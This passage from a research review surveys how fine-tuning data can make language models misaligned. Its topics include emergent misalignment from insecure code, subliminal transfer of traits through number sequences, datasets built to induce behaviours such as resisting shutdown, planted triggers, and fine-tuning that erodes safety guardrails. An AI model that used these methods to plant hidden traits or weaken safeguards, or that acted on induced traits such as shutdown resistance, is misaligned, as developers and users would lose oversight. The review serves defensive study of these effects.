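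Comparing whole conversations doesn't solve the problem. The secure and educational datasets produce the models with the most similar rates of misalignment, but they differ in both the requests and the code, so a distance that adds the two differences would put them farthest apart. A classifier given whole texts would probably also tell these two apart easily, because the users state their purpose. The cross-learning score from Sun and colleagues doesn't capture the harmful answers, since it is computed only on inputs like those in the two datasets.

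Models trained on the secure and educational datasets behave similarly only on some questions. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the same eight questions as a request for class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o trained on the educational data was only 0.3%. The measured distance between these datasets therefore depends on both the test inputs and the starting model.

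Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. Both models become broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code alone, so changing a tenth of the data makes a large difference.

They then added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the models to write their answers as Python text. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers with this prompt.

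| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The two mixtures contain very different amounts of insecure code, but GPT-4o's misalignment rate is nearly the same for both. On one question, which offers the model a wish, more insecure code sometimes led to less misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested six seeds at each of three mixtures and found that seed variation did not explain this result. A measure of distance from ordinary data that increases steadily with the share of insecure code would therefore rank some mixtures in the wrong order of misalignment on that question.

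The trigger can also be a topic. Another experiment used training data made up of recipes, in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the training data. They rewrote bad medical advice and strange aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

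They also found a direction in each fine-tuned model's activations (the internal numbers a network computes while processing an input) that is linked to misaligned answers. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and aesthetic preferences, two datasets that share a format but not a topic, had a cosine similarity of 0.80. The similarity was only 0.46 between medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code. An embedding that mostly reflects the topic of a text would instead score the second pair as more similar.

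### Numbers from a model that loves owls

A programmer could spot the difference between the insecure and secure datasets, but in subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, a fresh copy of the teacher's base model without the system prompt, became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

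Numbers from the teacher and numbers from the same model without the system prompt form another pair of datasets to compare. Both look random to a reader, and counting how often each number appears may not distinguish them either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's answers sharply weakened the effect. The shuffled dataset contains each number as often as the original does, so a distance based on number frequencies would be zero.

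The frequencies of the numbers matter more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random sequences that matched the teacher's answers only in how often each number came first. These sequences kept 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models with 160 million weights, but only 5–36% in OLMo models with about a billion weights.

### Why the starting weights matter

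Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small step Δ that strengthens the trait. The teacher's outputs on any set of prompts change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce its squared error from the teacher's outputs, its weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

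Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So the student's first step cannot take it away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ was itself a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also strengthens the trait, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its owl score is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1, so its output on number prompts also becomes 1. Training a student with the same starting weights to match this output raises both its weights, and therefore its owl score, to 0.5. Now suppose another student's output on number prompts is b − a. Training it to output 1 moves its weights to a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, so the same data lower its owl score. In a real network, the starting weights determine how the outputs respond to small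 changes in the weights, so training on the same numbers can affect two students with different starting weights in different ways.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the clearest demonstration, also by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs that nobody trains, which change only because they share the network's inner layers. A student that starts with the same weights as the teacher did then learns to match these extra outputs on random noise. The student picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits without training on any digits or labels.

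The theorem covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) point out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps continue towards the teacher. The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different weights; it just gives no reason to expect it.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect didn't occur when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests this with a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student built on the same Qwen model was trained on these answers. In one setup, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5% after training on the same teacher's answers, compared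 with 9.3% after training on answers from a Qwen model that had not learned to count letters. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. The two sets of answers were therefore far apart when measured with a Qwen student, but nearly equivalent when measured with a Nemotron student.

### Is the effect an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most experiments on subliminal learning with open models use LoRA. LoRA's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. A rank-1 update is the most restricted, and full fine-tuning has no such limit.

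Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks. Subliminal learning first grew stronger and then weaker as the rank increased. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect with full fine-tuning in three models. It explains subliminal learning as the student acquiring a fixed direction in its activations that imitates the teacher's system prompt.

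Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on context. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that said the Qwen model was ChatGPT. At rank 8, the fine-tuned model named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same system prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the rise and fall with rank came from using the same learning rate at every rank. Low ranks need a larger learning rate in this setup. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared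 with 3% after full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning needed more data, but with 500,000 sequences it transferred the preference strongly, as did training at every rank tested. Repeating a small dataset was less effective than using more varied data. High-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences showed a weaker preference than students trained twice on 25,800 different sequences. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that all of these choices favour simple solutions, and that learning a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them.

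This shows that subliminal learning does not require LoRA, and Tang and colleagues also found it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherent text, so their results show what is possible rather than what a typical developer would get. They also tested their students trained on numbers with the same default system prompt as in training, so their results do not contradict the finding by Nief and colleagues that the effect depends on context.

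Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected the strength of the effect much more than the seed used to train the student. Two datasets generated by the same teacher from the same prompts can therefore have noticeably different effects. A two-sample test would correctly find no difference between them, because they come from the same distribution.

### Noise or meaning?

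*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that the link between numbers and animals is mostly an accident of the model's weights. Some of the link may be meaningful. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the effect if it relied on meaningful connections, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

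Hadley and Gultepe say this doesn't prove that noise is the only cause, but it fits well with the role of shared weights. If they are right, a teacher that prefers tigers and one that prefers lions don't have to produce similar numbers.

The evidence in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) is harder to fit into this view. For each of 30 traits in a category such as colours, Zhao and Zhong trained a student on data from a teacher with that trait and measured how much the log-probability of each of the 30 possible answers rose. Related traits formed clusters in the resulting trait-transfer matrix, which has a row for each teacher's trait and a column for each answer. For instance, numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

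The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of cases, compared with about 3% if the order were random. The clusters appeared in all 30 conditions tested, which covered five models and data such as numbers, chemical symbols, mathematics solutions and code. So the data preserves at least some of a trait's meaning, even if accidental connections determine how strongly the trait transfers.

Zhao and Zhong also tested whether they could predict the matrix by comparing how two traits changed the teacher's probabilities for its next output, such as a number. Across twelve settings with a Qwen model, the correlation between the similarity of these changes and the amount of transfer ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. Here, a measure of dataset similarity does predict how the trained models answer questions. But it requires the teacher's exact probabilities as well as the text, and every student started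 from the same model as its teacher. The measure is also the same in both directions, whereas the transfer was often stronger in one direction.

### Transfer between different models

Shared weights help a teacher model pass a preference to a student, but they aren't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many Pythia students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from models with no such preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students. "Starting weights" here means the random weights before pretraining.

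| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. In these tests, 14% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 2.5 points. All of these effects are too frequent to be chance, but most are small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

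Ordinary text can pass a preference from one model to another more easily. In Draganov and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model that favoured a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed any answer that mentioned the target and used a language model that knew the target to look for subtler hints. Students from other model families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues explain that later investigations found those answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify.

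These results suggest that a trait passes between model families mainly when the text retains some of the trait's meaning, because different models learn similar meanings from their pretraining data. A connection between owls and certain numbers is more likely to be specific to one set of weights. This would also explain why the letter-counting skill didn't reach Nemotron through ordinary text, since there is no obvious way for an answer about another topic to hint at how to count letters.

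### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general explanation. They start from the observation that a language model's log-probabilities have a fairly simple structure. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r,

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r),

where φ(s) is a list of roughly 10,000 numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that depends only on the user's prompt and the response.

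Let v be φ for a system prompt such as "You really love owls" minus φ for no system prompt. The product v · ψ(p, r) estimates how much the system prompt raises the log-probability of the response r. For most responses, including those that have nothing to do with owls, this number is close to zero but not exactly zero.

Fine-tuning makes the training responses more likely without a system prompt. If ψ stays roughly fixed, fine-tuning does this by moving the φ for an empty system prompt in the direction of the sum of ψ over the training examples. When this sum points partly along v, the model starts to behave as if it had the system prompt.

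A small bias in each example can therefore add up. Suppose 10,000 examples each have a product with v of either 0.01 or −0.01, at random. The sum will typically be around 1 or −1, because most of the products cancel. But 5,000 examples that all have a product of 0.01 add up to 50. For a different trait, a different 5,000 examples would add up, so subsets of a single dataset can teach different traits even though each example seems harmless.

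The same explanation applies to numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher. The teacher generated them with a system prompt, so their average log-probability is higher with the prompt than without it. The difference between the two averages is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on preference data, which developers use to make a model favour one kind of response over another. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They chose subsets of ordinary preference datasets and removed examples directly related to the behaviour they wanted to produce. Depending on the subset, the trained models mentioned a particular animal more often, answered in a language that didn't appear in the data, or took on a harmful persona. The effects also appeared in models other than the one used to choose the subset. Shetty, Syla and Li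 (2026) describe these experiments in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a separate reproduction, in which training on the chosen pairs strengthened the target trait more than training on a random subset. Feng and colleagues also reproduced the effect, but found that it nearly disappeared when they weakened the penalty that keeps the student close to its original behaviour. The method seems to work less well on data without rejected responses. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that such datasets are less varied, and that their examples already push the model towards some other behaviour.

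Like data attribution, this account estimates the effect of a dataset by adding up the effects of its examples, which is only approximately right. It also assumes that ψ is roughly the same for different models, which would explain why chosen preference data affect several models. But if that were true of all text, number sequences should also transfer well between models, and they mostly don't. Perhaps ψ is much more similar across models for ordinary conversations than for random numbers.

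### One distance for every learner

A distance computed from text alone gives each pair of datasets a single value, but how far apart two datasets should be can depend on the student. One dataset contains the 25,800 sequences from the cat-loving teacher, and another contains similar sequences from the same model without the preference. After training on the first, a rank-1 student chooses cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned copy of the same model chooses them only 3% of the time. The datasets should therefore be far apart for the rank-1 student and close for the fully fine-tuned one. No single value can be right for both, even with better embeddings or larger samples.

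A dataset's text may still be enough to predict its effects in many practical cases. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets that seem ordinary but each encourage one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Ye and colleagues developed the datasets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, then fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on each one. In 72% of cases, the behaviour became more common in all five models. They conclude that the side effects are mostly properties of the data rather than of a particular model.

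The 72% may overstate how much of the effect is specific to each dataset. Ye and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original ones, not with models fine-tuned on neutral data. Many of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown even when they were designed for something else, probably because fine-tuning made the models more willing to engage with questions about shutdown. Some datasets also did not have the same effect when the researchers trained on them again.

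The effects were also less consistent across models when they were harder to predict. Ye and colleagues had three language models read each dataset and choose from a list the behaviour it would encourage. Of the datasets the readers judged correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those that all three readers got wrong. A text-based distance is therefore least reliable for the datasets whose effects are hardest to notice by reading them.

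## Forecasting behaviour from a model's activations on the data

Reading a dataset often doesn't reveal what a model will learn from it. Ye and colleagues mention that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills made it more dishonest, which was discovered after deployment. Another approach is to run the dataset through the model before training on it, and look at the model's activations. The same text produces different activations in different models, so a measure based on activations can give a different result for each model. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that a measure needs to be able to do this.

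### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 (summarised in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, 2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make up facts.

The method starts from a short description of the trait. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The model under study then answers questions under both. The persona vector is

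v = (average activation over responses that show the trait) − (average activation over responses that don't).

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied this recipe to 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, the researchers generated 2,400 responses of each kind and scored every response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. They kept only the traits for which the opposing prompts could change the score by at least 50 points.

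Chen, Arditi and colleagues checked that the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations while it generated text. Adding the evil vector produced responses about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector produced responses that flattered the user.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, they measured how far its responses lie from the model's own responses along the persona vector. This is the projection difference,

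ΔP = the average, over all training examples, of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v̂.

Here x is a prompt, y is the response in the dataset, and y′ is the model's own response to the same prompt before training. The function a gives the average activation over a response, and v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length 1.

The model's own responses matter because training on text the model would have written anyway changes it little. Suppose a dataset of villains' speeches has an average projection of 4.6 on the evil vector, and a dataset of harmful medical advice has 2.6. If the model's own responses to the same prompts average 4.2 and 1.0, the projection differences are 0.4 and 1.6. The medical advice should therefore change the model more, even though the speeches have the higher average projection.

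The projection difference can also detect a change in the users' requests. The assistant writes the same code in the insecure and educational datasets, but its activations on that code depend on what the user asked for.

### Tests of the projection difference

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated various fine-tuning datasets that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to making up facts. In one, the assistant gives wrong answers to mathematics problems, and models trained on it showed all three traits.

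After fine-tuning, the trait scores correlated strongly with how far the model's activations had moved along the persona vectors. Measuring that movement requires fine-tuning the model first, but the projection difference can be computed beforehand, and Anthropic reports that it predicted well which datasets would produce which traits. But the researchers had built the datasets to produce these traits, so some of the effects were probably large and easy to rank.

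A more convincing test used ordinary data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained models on the examples with the highest projection difference for a trait, on those with the lowest, and on a random set. Compared with models trained on the random set, those trained on the highest examples showed more of the trait, and those trained on the lowest typically showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait.

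Some of the selected examples were unexpected, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector, and responses to vague questions, which encouraged models to make things up. But the test compares the two extremes of a very large collection, which is easier than ranking two ordinary datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest testing such methods on their own collection of datasets with surprising side effects.

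*Concept Influence* (2026) compares the projection difference with influence functions. On 1,000 examples, the projection difference was almost ten times as efficient, even without counting the time influence functions take to compute the inverse Hessian. Most of the projection difference's time went into generating the model's own responses. A simpler filter based on the same kind of vector was more than 20 times as efficient as influence functions, but it failed in some cases where the projection difference worked well, such as finding mathematics examples that make a model evil.

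### Injecting the average of a dataset

A persona vector covers one trait. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast behaviour without first building a vector for each trait. They call the task Data2Behavior. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied learning rates in proxy models.)

Their method runs each training example through the untrained-on model and records the activations at the last token. It averages these over the dataset to get one vector h for each layer. While the model answers a test question, the method then changes the activations a in each layer to

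a + αh,

where α sets the strength of the injection. The forecast is simply how often the altered model shows the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets that transmit a preference without mentioning it. The panda dataset consists of number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for pandas, and the others contain ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

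| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast | Actual change (points) | Forecast change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −72.4 | +7.2 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close to the actual changes. But all four forecast changes lie between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. The forecasts put the four datasets in the right order, but this could easily be luck, because the forecasts for Reagan and pandas differ by only 0.2 points and those for the United Kingdom and New York by only 0.4.

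A general effect of fine-tuning partly explains the wrong forecast for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself must have caused most of the drop. Compared with that control, the New York dataset raised the preference by 2.6 points. The method may therefore have detected the dataset's own effect but missed the much larger general effect.

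### Choosing the strength after seeing the results

The choice of α is a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. In an appendix, they describe the chosen strength as the one that brings out the behaviour most while the model still writes coherently.

Setting α = 0 changes nothing, so the model's original rate is always among the possible forecasts. If the "best" α is the one that gives the highest rate, the forecast can never fall below the original rate, and the method could not have predicted the drop for New York. If "best" means closest to the rate after fine-tuning, choosing α requires already knowing the result being forecast. A fair test would choose α using some datasets and then forecast the effects of others with that value.

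The results depend heavily on the strength α. When Wang and colleagues computed h from 32 examples of the Reagan dataset, the model named Reagan 18.8% of the time at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2, and 3.2% at α = 3, where the text starts to break down. No strength gave a rate close to the actual 98.4%. The number of examples mattered much less. At α = 1, four examples gave 15.6% and 256 gave 16.6%. But every example in this dataset came from the biased teacher, and Wang and colleagues expect forecasting to be harder when such examples are mixed with ordinary data.

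They also treated a forecast as a failure, and recorded it as zero, if it differed from the original rate by less than a threshold that varied with the model and task. This is why all the forecasts for ordinary data appear as zero, and it may make the contrast with the biased data look clearer than it was.

The second set of tests measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts.

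| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers after fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 47.9% | 45.1% |
| Insecure code | 45.4% | 44.9% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.9% | 52.1% |
| Instructions with safety topics | 41.9% | 47.3% |

The forecasts were right that every dataset would raise the rate from its original 40.8%. They also ranked the two datasets in each related pair correctly. But they put both sets of instructions above both sets of code, when the reverse was true, so the rank correlation over all four is −0.6. The differences are only a few points, so a different seed might change the order.

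The method uses less computation than fine-tuning. For pandas, it took 449 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds. But it can underestimate effects on other models. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the actual figure was 63.4%. Eight datasets are too few to establish how often such forecasts are right. AlignmentForecastBench, the benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), uses 32.

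### Which concepts preference training will change

Preference data pairs preferred responses with rejected ones, which provides a built-in comparison. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to forecast the effects of training on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

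Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's ordinary instruction data. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a table. Because one concept can be spread over several narrow features, they grouped features that tend to be active together.

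The global forecast groups the pairs by which concepts appear in either response, ignoring which response people preferred. Within each group, a concept's score is how much more often it appears in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, minus the same difference for all the other pairs. Suppose that in one group, 20% of the preferred responses and 60% of the rejected ones contain a refusal, a difference of −0.4. If the difference for the other pairs is 0.1, the score is −0.5, and we would expect DPO to make refusals rarer in conversations of that kind. Some concepts appear more often in preferred responses simply because those responses are longer, and the subtraction helps correct for this.

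A second, local forecast starts from the prompts. It finds prompts with similar features and checks which concepts distinguish the preferred responses to them.

To test both forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO. They had it answer prompts from Dolci before and after training, and compared the change in its features with each forecast. R² was 0.9 for the global forecast and 0.58 for the local one. They attribute the lower figure to the small size of the local groups, which often contain only about 0.1% of the data.

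Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the 0.9 as evidence that one can predict which behaviours preference training will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is building the method into a product. The result is impressive but narrower than that claim. The 0.9 measures agreement across concepts for one dataset and one model, so it doesn't measure how well the method would rank several datasets. The test prompts also came from Dolci itself, where one would expect the model to pick up the features of preferred responses because DPO directly rewards them. Emergent misalignment is hard to forecast because it appears in conversations unlike the training data.

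The method also led the researchers to specific problems, which they confirmed in trained models. Many preferred responses in Dolci comply with unsafe requests, often because the user presents them as fiction. After DPO, models from the Llama and Olmo families refused fewer harmful requests. Using the local forecast, the researchers predicted that DPO would encourage invented web links in answers about sensitive topics, flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions, and a genre of fan fiction in which fish die from the smell of a character passing gas. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the flattery on physics questions.

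Bhalla and colleagues also tested how strongly the data could spread a planted effect. They rewrote responses to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. The share of altered examples is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. Goodfire reports that the method found the goblin mentions in the data.

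If the forecast has identified the cause of a behaviour, removing the responsible examples should also prevent that behaviour. This worked only partly. The researchers tried to prevent four narrow behaviours, and the best intervention reduced each one on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. When they filtered out the strange fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more examples of it in the earlier instruction data, and suspect that DPO on related examples had strengthened a tendency the model already had.

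### Fine-tuning data that resembles the safety data

Developers often fine-tune models that others have already trained to refuse harmful requests. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the damage fine-tuning does to this safety training depends on how similar the new data is to the original safety data.

One study kept the fine-tuning data fixed and varied the safety data. The researchers started with 7,774 harmful prompts and the responses of an existing chat model trained for safety. For each fine-tuning dataset, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the same number of the least similar, and a random set. They measured similarity as the average cosine similarity between last-token activations from a chat model without safety training. They then trained a model on each set of safety examples and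 fine-tuned it on the corresponding fine-tuning dataset.

The fine-tuning datasets were 100 harmless lists, 100 harmful answers, the general instruction dataset Alpaca, and SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of unsafe outputs on a safety benchmark for models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B, most similar safety data | Llama-2-7B, least similar | Llama-2-13B, most similar | Llama-2-13B, least similar |
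|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Harmless lists | 74.3 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Harmful answers | 67.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| SAMSum | 39.0 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 70.0 |

The models trained on similar safety data usually ended up less safe, even when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Many of the gaps are small enough to come from random seeds, which moved a similar score by as much as nine points in experiments by Fraser and colleagues. But similar safety data gave the worse result in 31 of 32 comparisons, counting both sizes of safety dataset and two Gemma models, and leaving out runs with extra defences.

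Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter models trained on similar safety data already gave unsafe outputs 16.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for those trained on dissimilar data. This initial difference could account for part of the 10-point gap on SAMSum. It can't explain the largest gap, 20 points for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples, because those models started only about two points apart on average.

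The harmless lists, which contain advice such as tips for staying healthy, damaged the smaller Llama model's safety more than the 100 harmful answers did. Hsiung and colleagues found these lists by grouping Alpaca's examples by their activations, without looking for anything harmful. They suggest that a model overfits when its data is too uniform, and that safety training on a narrow range of prompts is easier to undo.

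This similarity predicts what happens when a model trains on one dataset and then another, so it is closer to transferability than to similarity of behaviour. In the earlier transfer experiments, similarity usually helped, but here the second dataset is more likely to undo the effect of the first when the two are similar.

### Which answers change, and by how much

All of these methods forecast an average effect, but emergent misalignment affects answers to some questions much more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied this unevenness in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using models they fine-tuned with LoRA on insecure code, bad advice and other narrow datasets.

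Models with a lower training loss usually gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for one that fitted the data equally well but caused less misalignment. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between training loss and the alignment score was 0.84. No schedule had both a lower loss than another and an alignment score more than 1.5 points higher out of 100. So two datasets can appear to differ only because a model has learned one of them more thoroughly.

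The model's earlier tendencies had a weaker influence. Zhang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its pretrained version, before any instruction or safety training. On the two larger sets of questions, the two models' scores for individual questions had an average correlation of about 0.3.

They also tried to predict these scores from the activations each question produced before the narrow fine-tuning. The predictions had an R² between 0.22 and 0.52 on held-out questions. However, they fitted the predictor to scores from models they had already fine-tuned, so it can't forecast the effect of a new dataset, only fill in results for new questions after training on a dataset.

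The third part of the study compared the training prompts with the test questions and found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for both in similar directions. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar its shift was to theirs. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3% for an overlap with random directions. In the last layer, the overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

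This suggests that the prompts in a dataset help determine which other questions the model will answer differently after training, while the responses determine how those answers change. That fits the other results, but the evidence for it comes from only three combinations of model and data, all using Qwen models with 32 billion weights.

### A distance along chosen behaviours

These methods all pass the data through a model like the one to be trained, and most of them reduce it to a score for each behaviour or concept of interest. We could compare two datasets by comparing their scores. With K persona vectors, each dataset A has K projection differences, and one possible distance is

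D(A, B) = √( Σ_k [ΔP_k(A) − ΔP_k(B)]² ),

where k runs over the traits. If both datasets have the same prompts, as the secure and insecure code do, the model's own responses cancel out. Each term is then just the difference between the two sets of training responses along one persona vector, so there is no need for the slow step of generating responses. None of these studies tests such a distance.

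Unlike Task2Vec, a similarity measure based on trait scores would keep the sign of an effect, so a dataset that makes a model more sycophantic would be far from one that makes it less so. Unlike text similarity, it would ignore differences in topic unless they affect one of the traits. But it would depend on someone choosing the right traits. Two datasets with equal scores for evil, sycophancy and made-up facts could still differ in whether they make a model favour owls.

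An average score also can't represent a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations, the projection difference should grow roughly in proportion to the share of insecure code, so it would be about 4.5 times as large at 90% as at 20%. Yet in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o's misalignment depended on the system prompt and hardly at all on the share of insecure code. (Only OpenAI could compute the projection difference for GPT-4o, since the method needs access to activations.)

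Activations measured before training also don't reflect how the model will be trained. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the rank-1 and fully fine-tuned students started as the same model and saw the same data, so their activations before training were identical. Any forecast based only on those activations would be the same for both students, but only the rank-1 student came to prefer cats strongly.

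## Forecasting misalignment by having a model read the dataset

Outsiders can't make activation-based forecasts for GPT-4.1 and many other commercial models. A simpler approach is to have a language model read the training data and predict how a model trained on it will behave. Human intuition isn't a strong alternative. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the first paper on emergent misalignment came out found the result highly unexpected.

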